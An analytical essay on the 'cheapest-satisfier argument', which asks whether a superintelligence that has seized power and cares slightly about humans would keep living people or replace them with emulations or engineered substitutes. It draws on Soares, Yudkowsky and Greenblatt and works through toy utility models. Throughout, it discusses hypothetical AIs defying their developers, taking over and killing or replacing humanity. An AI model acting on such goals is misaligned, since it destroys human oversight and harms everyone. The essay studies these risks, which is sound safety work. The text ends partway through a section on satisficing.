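# Would an AI that cares slightly about humans keep real people or cheaper substitutes?

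## The hope that a little care would be enough

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen to people if an AI system with goals of its own took control of the world. Some expect it to kill everyone. Others think it might care slightly about humans, and that this would be enough for it to keep them alive, since doing so would take almost none of its resources. The cheapest-satisfier argument is a reply to this hope. Even if the AI cares slightly about humans, it could satisfy that care either by keeping the people now living on Earth and their descendants, or by keeping something that it counts as human and that takes far fewer resources, such as people who exist only as computer simulations.

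### Superintelligence and its preferences

The argument concerns superintelligence, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2014. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* describes it as AI vastly smarter than human experts at virtually everything, including persuasion and novel-writing. Such a system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They train a large network by repeatedly adjusting it until its outputs score well, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One part of it, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that an AI that acts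 nicely 95 percent of the time may be doing so for reasons that have little to do with being 95 percent nice.

Misaligned AIs become dangerous to everyone when they have power. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses "takeover" to mean that AIs seize effectively all power. These AIs egregiously defy their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans controls them. Power that AIs gain by trading with people and keeping their side of the deals does not count.

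In this literature, a preference is whatever makes a system steer towards some outcomes and away from others, whether or not the system has feelings. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish has nothing like human passion, but it still contests every pawn because it searches for positions in which its side wins.

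A terminal preference is one that a system holds for its own sake, and an instrumental preference is one that serves a further goal. A farmer who keeps a horse only to pull a cart has an instrumental reason to feed it, which disappears when a tractor can do the work for less money. An owner who loves the horse keeps feeding it. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page of the supplement. After the car arrived, a few horses stayed useful and others had owners who were fond of them. But people cannot count on staying useful to a superintelligence, which could rearrange their matter and energy into something that serves it better. The remaining reason to keep people is fondness, or whatever an AI has in its place. In what follows, a weak preference is a terminal preference for which the AI will give up only a tiny share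 of its resources.

### Why indifference would be enough to kill people

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no preference for or against people would still kill them, because they live on energy and matter that it can use for something else. It could burn plants and animals as fuel. (Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that the figure is years old and unchecked.) The Sun would supply far more energy, and an AI that enclosed it in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches its light, would leave the Earth to freeze without touching the surface.

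An AI that mines asteroids can take the biosphere too, and the biosphere is worth taking as long as it yields more energy than the AI spends on collecting it. This answers the common reply that the AI could mine asteroids because space holds far more material than the Earth does. An AI also needs materials even though it is software, because software runs on physical machines. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, also from the supplement, compares this need with the human habit of digging giant pit mines in places where nobody wants to live. Soares gives a further reason, unrelated to fuel, which is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first.

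Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares under the post, disputes some of the details. He finds it more plausible that fast industrial growth would ruin the Earth's climate than that a Dyson sphere would darken the planet, and he thinks wars between AI systems are a likelier cause of death than simple indifference. Still, the optimists concede the main point. Greenblatt considers human extinction unlikely even after a takeover, but he writes in his notes that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive, internal or external, to keep humans alive, all humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Soares likewise said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect". So the hope depends on the AI having some reason, however faint, to spare people.

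### The size of the budget

How little care would be enough depends on the AI's resources, meaning matter, energy and the computation they make possible. A superintelligence could gather these from beyond the solar system. According to *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), expansion would require fast spacecraft that can cross between galaxies, reproduce themselves from the materials they find and carry out general instructions. A civilisation with such craft would fill a growing sphere whose edge moves at close to the speed of the ships, and it would gain control of perhaps thousands of superclusters of galaxies.

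The expansion of space is accelerating, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe, which holds about 20 billion galaxies. A ship that averages a fraction *f* of the speed of light gets *f* times as far as light does. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach roughly 20 billion × *f*³ galaxies. At half the speed of light that is 2.5 billion galaxies, and at a tenth it is 20 million.

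The table turns these totals into what a very small share of the budget would be.

| Share of all resources | Ships near light speed | Half light speed | A tenth of light speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A millionth | 20,000 galaxies | 2,500 galaxies | 20 galaxies |
| A billionth | 20 galaxies | 2.5 galaxies | 1/50 of a galaxy |
| A trillionth | 1/50 of a galaxy | 1/400 of a galaxy | 1/50,000 of a galaxy |

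If an average galaxy has 50 billion stars, even the smallest entry is about a million stars. Humanity now lives on less than a billionth of one star's light.

These are upper bounds, and they rest on assumptions. Other civilisations may already be expanding into the same space. Ord also works within the standard cosmological model, and warns that the analysis would need redoing if a theory without accelerating expansion replaced it. On the standard model, the number of reachable galaxies shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or some three galaxies. That loss explains why an indifferent AI might bother to use something as small as the biosphere for energy. Extra energy early on could let it start expanding sooner, and Soares notes that an earlier start means reaching more galaxies before they recede too far.

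Bostrom measures the same wealth in computation and calls it the cosmic endowment. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter of his book, it comes to at least 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives (lives run on computers by reproducing how a brain works). A billionth of that would be enough for 10^49 lives.

### Where a trace of care might come from

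Developers train today's language models on human writing and then reward the answers that people approve of. That writing is full of people caring about one another, animals and strangers. The hope is that an AI trained this way could go badly wrong and still keep some of that care. Christiano adds that minds seem to form preferences in messy ways, with many plausible routes to caring a little about the civilisation that made you. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies spend far more on preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

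Greenblatt guesses that there is around an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. His figure includes instrumental motives as well as care, such as a bargain with aliens who would pay the AI to keep humans alive. One reader who replied to the notes accepted the general reasoning but gave only about 1 percent to preferences left over from training. The reader argued that care precise enough to survive in a superintelligence would require very successful alignment work, which would probably have prevented the takeover in the first place.

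Yudkowsky and Soares are also doubtful. They suspect that growing fond of whatever ideas one encounters is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and a tribal past. Even if a young AI had this tendency, they expect it would mostly not last once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. They also distinguish an AI that has all of human values at a very low weight from one that has only a few fragments of them. The first could give people what they want using a tiny share of its resources. The second would not, however heavily it weighted those fragments. The hope that a little care would be enough depends on something close to the first case, but values garbled in training sound more like the second.

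None of these estimates is based on measurement. Humans are the only example we have of how a species this intelligent treats weaker creatures, and the good behaviour of present AI systems is poor evidence of what the same systems would do if their options were unrestricted. It seems fair to treat a trace of care as only a serious possibility.

### How the dispute arose

Soares started the current round of this debate in 2023 with two posts. *But why would the AI kill us?* made the argument about indifference described above. It deliberately set aside the AI that cares "a tiny bit", remarking only that producing even this much care is almost as hard as fully solving alignment. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argued that an AI will not develop broad, generous values by itself, but left open whether a much smaller kindness might arise without being planned.

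Christiano took up both omissions in the comments. He argued that sparing people takes so few resources that even a very weak preference for it would be enough, which raised the question of what exactly the AI would care about. Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but if it then built an optimised facsimile of them, he would not count that as letting people live.

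In his 2024 sunlight essay, Yudkowsky argued against the claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is big. He replied that a billionaire with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. He left for another day the question of whether an AI might want to spare the Earth.

The 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI would spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It lists many ways this could turn out badly, such as the AI digitising everyone's brain to save on matter. It leaves open which of the kinds of caring that training is likely to produce, if any, would keep people alive and well. The supplement treats the scenario as a side issue, and *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the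 AI is overwhelmingly more likely to consume the Earth and kill everyone.

In notes from the same year, Greenblatt put the odds much lower, with an expected death toll of about half of all people after a takeover and a 25 percent chance of literal extinction. But he observed that an AI that cares only slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, and he did not say which it would choose.

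In one hypothetical case, an AI has taken over and its ships travel at close to the speed of light. Among its many terminal preferences is one for "humans doing well", to which it will devote a billionth of its resources, or about twenty galaxies. It could leave the Earth as it is. It could also house people somewhere smaller, run them on computers, or make new beings that fit its idea of a human better than existing people do. Its preference isn't specifically for the eight billion people now alive, and it is looking for the best way to use those resources.

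## The argument, premise by premise

An AI that wants humans to do well, and will spend a billionth of its resources on this, still has to choose what to spend them on. The cheapest-satisfier argument is a prediction about that choice. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI has a weak preference about humans.
2. Things other than real humans meet this preference, at least in part.
3. Some of these substitutes use fewer resources than real humans do.
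4. The AI picks whichever option best serves all its goals together.
5. So the AI makes the substitutes, and spends what it saves on its other goals.

"Real humans" means the people alive when the AI takes power, and their descendants, living in biological bodies. A satisfier is any state of affairs that fully or partly meets a preference, and the cheapest satisfier uses the fewest resources for a given degree of satisfaction.

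The AI in this argument cares about something to do with people and isn't hostile to them. But living people are only one way to provide what it cares about, and probably not the best one.

### A preference for symmetry

Soares and Yudkowsky work through this kind of reasoning in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have often encountered the hope that an AI will keep humans because humans produce some good thing it values. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that preferred to make things simple would love humans because they are so good at simplifying. Elon Musk's company xAI has planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, expecting this to protect the humans who generate truths and inspire curiosity. Soares and Yudkowsky use symmetry as their example instead, because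 "truth" and "beauty" sound nice enough to hide the problem.

People would satisfy an AI's love of symmetry, but not very well. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical from left to right, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something far more symmetrical. Human factories make car wheels, which are very symmetrical, but the AI could turn human industry into factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

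Even if the AI has an odd notion of symmetry by which humans score highly, the people now alive wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical living person over and over, or by engineering new humans who are more symmetrical still. It also wouldn't let them run around, because storing them compactly leaves room to make more, so they would probably end up in something like farms.

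The symmetry example works well against the hope that some unrelated goal will happen to protect people. It is weaker against the hope that a little care would be enough, because an AI that loves symmetry doesn't care about humans at all, even when it is cloning them. But we can ask the same question about an AI that does care about humans, which is whether the people now alive would supply the most of whatever it values.

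### From eggs to welfare

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports the example with a comparison to farming. Factory farms keep chickens because people have no more efficient way to make eggs, and they often keep them in horrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers also bred faster-laying hens to replace the hens of a thousand years ago, and some modern meat chickens grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Cattle farmers don't let their animals choose their mates. Several start-ups are trying to make beef without cows, and there would be far fewer cows if they succeeded.

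All of this concerns animals that people use for a product. An egg farmer cares about a hen's life only as far as it affects the number of eggs. An AI with a weak preference for humans doing well is in a different position, as Soares and Yudkowsky partly concede. They point out that the pressure on farms to treat chickens better comes from people who care directly about chickens. They also allow that an AI that specifically cared about human welfare would differ from one that valued symmetry or truth. This is a large concession, because many optimists are hoping for direct care about welfare.

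The cruelty of farming mostly doesn't carry over to such an AI, which has no reason to keep humans in bad conditions if it wants them to do well. But the replacement of one kind of animal by another does carry over, because caring about how well creatures live doesn't settle which creatures there should be. Someone who cares about the welfare of chickens wants existing chickens to live decently, but may be happy for farmers to switch to a healthier breed, or to keep no chickens at all once there is a good substitute for eggs.

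An AI that wanted as much human welfare as possible would look for the kind of human that yields the most welfare per unit of resources, and breed or build that kind, much as the farmer would choose hens for their eggs. These humans might be very happy, but they probably wouldn't include anyone now alive.

The farming analogy doesn't apply if the AI cares about particular individuals. A woman who loves one old hen won't trade it for a happier one. The analogy is good evidence about preferences for a product, fair evidence about preferences for welfare in general, and no evidence about care for particular people.

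### Three ways for a substitute to win

The numbered premises leave a gap. A substitute that only partly meets the AI's preference could be cheap and still be a bad bargain, so the AI has to weigh what it loses against what it saves. Suppose for simplicity that its goals add up. The value of an option to the AI is then

*H* + *O* − *kC*

Here *H* is the value the AI gets from the option through its preference about humans. *O* is the value, positive or negative, of the humans' or substitutes' traits to the AI's other goals. *C* is how many resources they use, and *k* is the value of a unit of resources to those other goals. The AI replaces real humans if some substitute has a higher total.

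An AI could prefer substitutes to real people because they use fewer resources, better satisfy its preference about humans, or better suit its other goals. These reasons lead to different futures, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others, but people often conflate them.

#### The same satisfaction for less

In the simplest case, the AI thinks a substitute would be just as good as real humans and use fewer resources. It might run people on computers as emulations, or store a record of each brain without running it. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks some of the possibilities by the resources they would use. Preserving the Earth would use the most, keeping people's bodies alive would use less, and keeping people only as emulations would use less still. He guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that emulations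 might take about a trillionth.

Suppose keeping the Earth did take a full billionth of the AI's resources. For the AI with ships close to light speed, this is twenty galaxies. Emulating everyone would take a fiftieth of a galaxy, so the AI would save 99.9 percent of what it had set aside for humans. But that saving would add only about a billionth to what it has for everything else. The argument therefore depends on the AI making savings that are tiny next to its total resources.

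The AI also decides whether a substitute is just as good, and people might disagree. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists, among other possibilities, an AI that digitises everyone's brain, puts the results in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first digital humans to master that environment then become its permanent dictators. An AI that cared only about whether human minds were still running would count this as a complete success.

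#### More satisfaction from the same resources

Another AI might always value more of whatever it likes about humans. It could then use everything it sets aside for humans to make the beings that supply the most of it. On Bostrom's figures, a billionth of the cosmic endowment would support 10^49 emulated lives, or about 10^39 for every person now alive. Smaller or simpler minds would allow even more. The argument's conclusion needs a small change for this AI, since it makes the substitutes but has no resources left over to use elsewhere.

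In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that people are safe if the AI enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy any of the "puppets" it could build from their atoms. An AI that likes people could still replace them with something it likes more.

The substitutes might not be human in any ordinary sense. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that wants free people to get what they want, but counts all life forms almost equally as people. It builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. They use this example to illustrate how widely such a preference could range, not as a prediction.

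A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes on Redwood Research gave an example closer to how developers train AI. The reader guessed that if some human-related goals survived in an AI that took over, 99 percent of the time the result would be low-fidelity simulated humans who praise the AI's work around the clock. The reader called the 99 percent a made-up number. Developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, so it might come to value approval itself. It would then need the least computation to get approval from a crude simulation with just enough of a person in it to count as giving praise. Simulating anything else about the person would waste computation.

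A preference for approval is a preference for something that humans produce, so it has more in common with the farmer's wish for eggs than with care about welfare. The example shows how badly things could go if training left an AI with that preference, but it is much less relevant to an AI that cares how people's lives go.

The same reader also described a preference that would protect people. Suppose the AI loses one unit of value for each living human it kills, and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion units, as much as it could gain from eight million stars. It would therefore leave people alive if that meant giving up fewer than eight million stars. Making new humans wouldn't cancel the loss from killing the old ones. The reader added that giving humans a star of their own would be worth only 10 units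 to this AI. It would therefore keep them alive and perhaps happy, but give them nothing beyond what that required.

#### Humans edited to suit other goals

The AI's other goals may also bear on what humans are like. It might then change people, or make new ones, even if this took more resources than leaving everyone alone. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares this with how people would treat nature if they had complete control over it. Even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. They might let parasitic larvae keep tunnelling through living flesh only if the larvae anaesthetised their victims first. They do want to preserve nature, but they also want less suffering, so they would preserve an edited version of it. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to change them. It might make the changes directly, or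 let humanity develop while steering that development towards its own strange tastes.

Soares had used the same comparison under *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why he wouldn't count an optimised facsimile of humans as survival. People who decided to preserve the environment might well change it deeply, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their aesthetic tastes. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way would produce a facsimile of it.

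The analogy is strongest when the preference to preserve is weak. An AI that gives humans a billionth of its resources cares far more about its other goals. If those goals have even a slight bearing on what humans should be like, they could easily outweigh its wish to keep humans as they are. But they may have no bearing on it. People in the example edit nature because their opinions about suffering and beauty apply to animals. An AI whose other goals were all about, say, the arrangement of distant stars would have no reason to prefer an edited human to an ordinary one.

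Greenblatt thinks an AI could end up with specific preferences about humans because humans are so prominent in its training. In his notes for Redwood Research, he mentions strange outcomes such as an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He considers such outcomes unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive. He estimates about an 8 percent chance that many people die because an AI actively wants to kill them, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them.

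That reason makes editing somewhat less worrying, but it makes replacement more likely. If reflection turns a preference about living people into a more general one, other beings are more likely to satisfy it.

### Where the objections apply

One could deny premise 1 and hold that the AI won't care about humans at all, which Soares and Yudkowsky think is the most likely case. The cheapest-satisfier argument would then no longer apply, but people would still die from the AI's indifference unless it had another reason to spare them.

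The most direct objection is to premise 2. If the AI cares about particular people, new humans don't satisfy its preference, however many or how happy they are. The AI might instead care about existing creatures getting what they want. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. This respect would lead an AI to leave humans alone because they already exist, as it would a species of intelligent octopuses, but it wouldn't lead the AI to create humans if there were none.

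These forms of care protect people from different things. An AI attached to particular people won't replace them with others, but it might still edit them. An AI that respects their wishes or boundaries would also have to leave them unedited, unless they wanted the changes.

Almost nobody disputes premise 3, that some substitutes would take fewer resources than real people. The usual reply is that the difference is too small to matter. Christiano's argument that even a weak preference can have a large effect depends on this reply. In his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

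This reply is strong against an AI that would replace people to save resources, but only if the AI gets something from real humans, however slight, that it can't get from substitutes. If it values the two exactly equally, saving even a trillionth of its resources is a reason to switch. The reply is weaker against an AI that wants as much human welfare as it can get, because that AI weighs keeping the Earth against the happier lives it could support with the same resources. It has almost no force against an AI that wants to edit people, because that AI isn't trying to save resources.

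Premise 4 requires the AI to search for the best option, which it might not do. Greenblatt observes in his Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never do well at meeting tiny priorities that take few resources and are unlike the rest of what they do. An AI might be similar, although he thinks that one carrying out a massive industrial expansion could be better able to meet them. If it never acted on its weak preference about humans, it wouldn't build the substitutes, but it wouldn't protect people from the expansion either.

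An AI that settled for the first acceptable option would be much better for real people. They already exist, so if they were good enough, it would not need to look further. If it does keep looking, its choice will depend on how much it still gains from more humans, or better ones, once it has some.

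## How the shape of a preference decides what it buys

Someone who wants a home stops buying after one house, but a property investor may want another no matter how many they already own. Similarly, two AIs could both care only slightly about humans and still treat the Earth very differently, because one would be satisfied with a limited number of humans while the other would always want more.

### Four shapes

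Suppose an AI likes there to be humans. Let *x* be the number of humans and *N* the number now alive, eight billion. The table shows four simple ways the AI's satisfaction could depend on *x*.

| Shape | Satisfaction | 4 billion humans | 8 billion | 16 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | *x*/*N* | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Bounded | 1 − e^(−*x*/*N*) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Satiable | *x*/*N* up to 1, then always 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
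| Threshold | 0 below *N*, then always 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a linear preference, each further human adds as much as the one before, so no number is enough. A bounded preference has a ceiling. In the version shown here, each human adds less than the last and the AI never reaches the ceiling. A satiable preference reaches its ceiling with finite resources. A threshold preference is an all-or-nothing kind of satiable preference, and it could be dangerous. If 7.9 billion people survived a takeover but the threshold were higher, the AI would lose nothing by letting them die.

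If an AI's preference about humans and its other goals are all linear, it puts all its resources into whatever produces the most value per unit. It therefore turns everything into humans or makes none at all, and never devotes just a billionth of its resources to them. For a weak preference to secure humans a small share, either that preference or the AI's other goals must have diminishing returns, or something else must set the share.

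### Real humans against emulations

Suppose the AI's other goals are linear, so that spending a share *r* of its resources on them is worth *r*. Its preference about humans, by contrast, can be fully satisfied. Keeping real humans takes a billionth (10^-9) of its resources and gives a satisfaction of 1, the maximum. Emulating them takes a trillionth (10^-12) and gives 1 − *d*, where *d* is how far emulations fall short in the AI's view. The weight *w* is how much the AI values full satisfaction, so it is also the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up for it.

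These costs are only illustrative. They are round versions of Greenblatt's guesses for preserving the Earth and for keeping people as emulations, and he thinks that both might cost less. The AI's three options are worth:

- real humans: *w* + 1 − 10^-9
- emulations: *w*(1 − *d*) + 1 − 10^-12
- neither: 1

The AI prefers real humans to emulations if how much it cares, multiplied by the extra satisfaction it gets from real humans (*w* × *d*), is greater than the extra resources they use (10^-9 − 10^-12, or almost exactly a billionth).

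| Weight *w* | How much worse emulations must be for the AI to keep real humans |
| --- | --- |
| A ten-billionth | It never keeps them |
| Two billionths | About 50% |
| A hundred-millionth | About 10% |
| A millionth | About 0.1% |
| A thousandth | About 0.0001% |

If the AI gives its preference about humans a weight below one billionth, it never keeps real humans, because keeping them would take more resources than fully satisfying that preference is worth to it. It may still run emulations. At a weight of one ten-billionth, it would run them even if they gave only 2 percent of the satisfaction that real humans give.

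At a weight of a millionth, the AI only has to consider emulations 0.1 percent worse to keep real people. This supports the hope that a little care would be enough, and the AI may care more than that. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that an AI would have a motivation above a thousandth to keep humans alive.

But a larger weight helps real people only if *d* is positive. If the AI thinks emulations are better, perhaps because they suffer less, caring more about humans makes it more determined to replace them.

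The risk of loss matters too. An AI that has all the humans it wants can still use resources to make sure it keeps them, and backed-up software may be easier to protect than bodies. Suppose real humans have a 99.7 percent chance of lasting and emulations have a 99.9 percent chance. Even if emulations are 0.1 percent less satisfying, the AI's expected satisfaction is about 0.998 with emulations and 0.997 with real humans, so it would choose emulations.

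The example also assumes a patient AI. Greenblatt mentions that an impatient one might lose more than a millionth of what it values by delaying its expansion for a month. If keeping real humans caused that delay and emulating them didn't, a weight of a millionth would no longer be enough for the AI to keep real humans. Even with a weight of a thousandth, it would keep them only if it considered emulations more than 0.1 percent worse.

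### Whether more emulations can fill the gap

In this example, the AI can't make up for *d* by running more emulations, but with other preferences it could. Economists call two goods perfect substitutes when a buyer will exchange them at the same rate however much of each the buyer has. An AI that adds up humans, counting each emulation as 0.999 of a person, treats people and emulations this way. It would gain by replacing 1,000 people with 1,002 emulations, so its slight preference for real people would give them almost no protection.

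Suppose this AI has a fixed budget for humans of a billionth of its resources. Under the illustrative figures, that supports eight billion real people or eight trillion emulations. The AI chooses whichever gives it more satisfaction per unit of resources. If each additional real person takes 1,000 times the resources of an emulation, the AI has to value a real person 1,000 times as highly as an emulation before it will choose real people. The satiable AI with a weight of a millionth only had to prefer real people by a margin of 0.1 percent.

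The relevant quantity here is the resources needed for each additional person. If most of the resources needed to keep humanity go toward leaving the Earth habitable at all, the second billion people may require very little more, and the ratio could be far below 1,000.

There are many preferences between perfect substitutes and goods that can't replace each other at all. Economists describe them by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures by what percentage a buyer changes the proportions of two goods when their relative price changes by 1 percent. A standard formula for the satisfaction from *R* real humans and *E* emulations is

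(*R*^ρ + *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

When keeping a real human takes 1,000 times as many resources as running an emulation, an AI with this preference keeps 1,000^σ emulations for every real human. The next table shows how it would divide a budget of a billionth.

| Elasticity σ | Real people | Emulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 0.5 | 7.8 billion | 245 billion |
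| 1 | 4 billion | 4 trillion |
| 2 | 8 million | 8 trillion |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 8 trillion |

The formula gives real people and emulations equal importance in every row. The rows differ only in how readily one can substitute for the other, and that difference is enough to reduce the number of real people from eight billion to none. Even the higher numbers may not protect anyone now alive, because the AI could count newly made biological people as real humans.

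Environmental economists have a similar dispute about nature. Supporters of weak sustainability say a country may cut down a forest if it invests the proceeds in factories or schools worth at least as much, because it only has to maintain its total stock of capital. Supporters of strong sustainability reply that a country has to preserve some parts of nature, such as the ozone layer, because nothing people make could replace them. Herman Daly, who held this second view, often gave the example of fishing boats, which are useless without fish.

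An AI that thought about humanity in the first way would accept any replacement that kept humanity's total value, by its own measure, from falling, while one that thought in the second way would keep the people. Both could truthfully say they wanted to preserve humanity. Economists can decide which parts of nature are irreplaceable by studying what forests and fish do for people, but whether the AI treated people as irreplaceable would depend on whatever preference its training happened to produce.

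One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought fakes would usually be good enough, since a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet. A toy works for a child who wants something soft to hold, but much less well for someone whose dog has just died. The comparison mainly shows that people can describe two very different preferences as wanting a pet.

### From slight caring to a slight share

Another reader commenting on the Redwood Research notes called it a fallacy to assume, as the hope often does, that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a slight share of its resources. If preserving the Earth takes one galaxy, that may be only a billionth of what the AI can reach, but it is still a hundred billion stars. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches instead of spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

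Greenblatt had estimated a chance of around 20 percent that a small motivation would fail to keep people alive. The reader thought failure was the default, because a small motivation has no effect unless the AI also has some further feature, such as a taste for variety or diminishing returns on its other goals.

The reader's toy model also applies to long plans. Suppose a language model is choosing what to do with a galaxy, and it picks options at random, with better odds for the ones it prefers. It might choose a preserved Earth one time in a hundred if it chose only once. If the plan required it to make that choice ten separate times, the chance would fall to one in 10^20. This could matter for a system that keeps reconsidering, but it matters less for a superintelligence that settles on a plan and follows it.

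Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant more than a slight liking, because the AI would actually give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, even if it knew how much it could do with them. He agreed that an AI might prefer humans to survive and still let them die because it wanted the galaxy more.

He also agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the creatures that were using the matter first. But many human motives concern more than the final arrangement. Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little.

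The reader answered that people, and groups that bargain over a budget, often do care in relative terms, but that this poorly describes an AI trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding behaviour that scores well). A harsher comment in the thread compared Greenblatt's idea to the human tendency to react similarly to large and small numbers, and predicted that a superintelligence with this tendency would lose many of its general abilities.

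That seems too strong, because a perfectly consistent agent can care about humans in relative terms. Suppose the AI multiplies the things it values instead of adding them, so that an outcome is worth *H*^*s* × *O*^(1−*s*), where *H* is the amount it gets of what it likes about humans, *O* is the amount it gets of everything else, and *s* is a billionth. This AI always devotes exactly a billionth of its resources to *H*, however much it has. It never lets *H* fall to zero, since that would make the outcome worthless. But if it counts emulations towards *H*, it could still devote the entire billionth to them.

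Diminishing returns on the AI's other goals would help even more. Suppose these goals are worth 1 − e^(−20*r*) instead of *r*, so that the AI gets half of what it wants from them with the first 3.5 percent of its resources. Once it has nearly all its resources, another billionth of them is worth only about 4 × 10^-17 to it. The AI then prefers real humans to emulations if *w* × *d* is greater than that, a threshold about 24 million times lower than before. An AI whose other goals level off in this way could therefore keep real people even if it cared about them far less.

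The reader is right about the inference. In the worked example, an AI with a weight below a billionth likes humans but lets them die. Greenblatt avoids the fallacy by defining slight caring as a willingness to give up resources, which leaves open how likely training is to produce it. His definition is also quite broad. It would include an AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources, which on the illustrative figures is too little to keep real humans and barely enough for emulations.

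The AI's weak preference for humans would also compete with its other weak preferences. Billions of things might each seem worth a billionth of the universe, and the AI couldn't give that much to all of them. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that the billionaire with $170 billion couldn't spend $77 on each of three billion things. The reader who raised the fallacy added that a small preference for making the Earth more beautiful or more law-abiding might lead the AI to kill everyone on it. But an AI with billions of galaxies could satisfy most such preferences elsewhere.

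### A preference about what to do

Greenblatt's example of people who won't kill aliens for their resources suggests another kind of preference. An AI might be unwilling to kill humans, rather than wanting there to be living humans. This constrains its actions, so it chooses the plan that best serves its other goals from among those that don't involve killing anyone.

An AI with a constraint against killing would refuse to kill one person to stop another AI from killing two, whereas an AI whose goal was to have as few killings as possible would do it. The AI with the constraint would also refuse to kill people and run emulations in their place, even if it thought the resulting world would be just as good.

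Some designs for safe AI give certain values this kind of priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five scores: for deferring to humans, preserving their access to its off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing its task. The agent compares plans by the most important score first and uses the lower ones only to break ties. Nayebi does this by giving the higher scores much larger weights. Because the task score is bounded, no amount of success at the task can make up for failing to defer to humans.

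This shows that an agent can consistently refuse to trade away some values, but developers would have to build it that way. It is weak evidence about an AI that has already defied its developers. An AI would also give up any amount of resources to respect an absolute constraint, so such a constraint isn't a weak preference. An AI with only a weak reluctance to kill would still kill people if sparing them took too many resources.

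Even a reluctance to kill people could make a large difference. In the worked example, the AI might have no objection to a world of emulations but lose some satisfaction if it has to kill people to get there. That loss counts towards *d*. At a weight of a millionth, a loss of only 0.1 percent of its full satisfaction would be enough to save everyone.

A strict ban on killing people would still let the AI prevent anyone from having children and wait a century for everyone to die. The ban is also hard to apply when the AI is uncertain, because almost any large industrial project has some chance of killing somebody. To do anything, the AI would need to decide how much risk is acceptable, which would mean weighing people's lives against its other goals again.

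### Whether an AI would stay satisfied

People would be safer with an AI that settled for the first acceptable option. Economists use Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" for this, and call an agent that looks for the best option a maximiser.

Yudkowsky doubts that a satisficer would stay one. In *Reflective stability*, he calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice, it would only build successors that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser, since the maximiser would produce a good enough result. In his sunlight essay, he compares this to a very lazy person for whom the laziest option could be to create hard-working genies.

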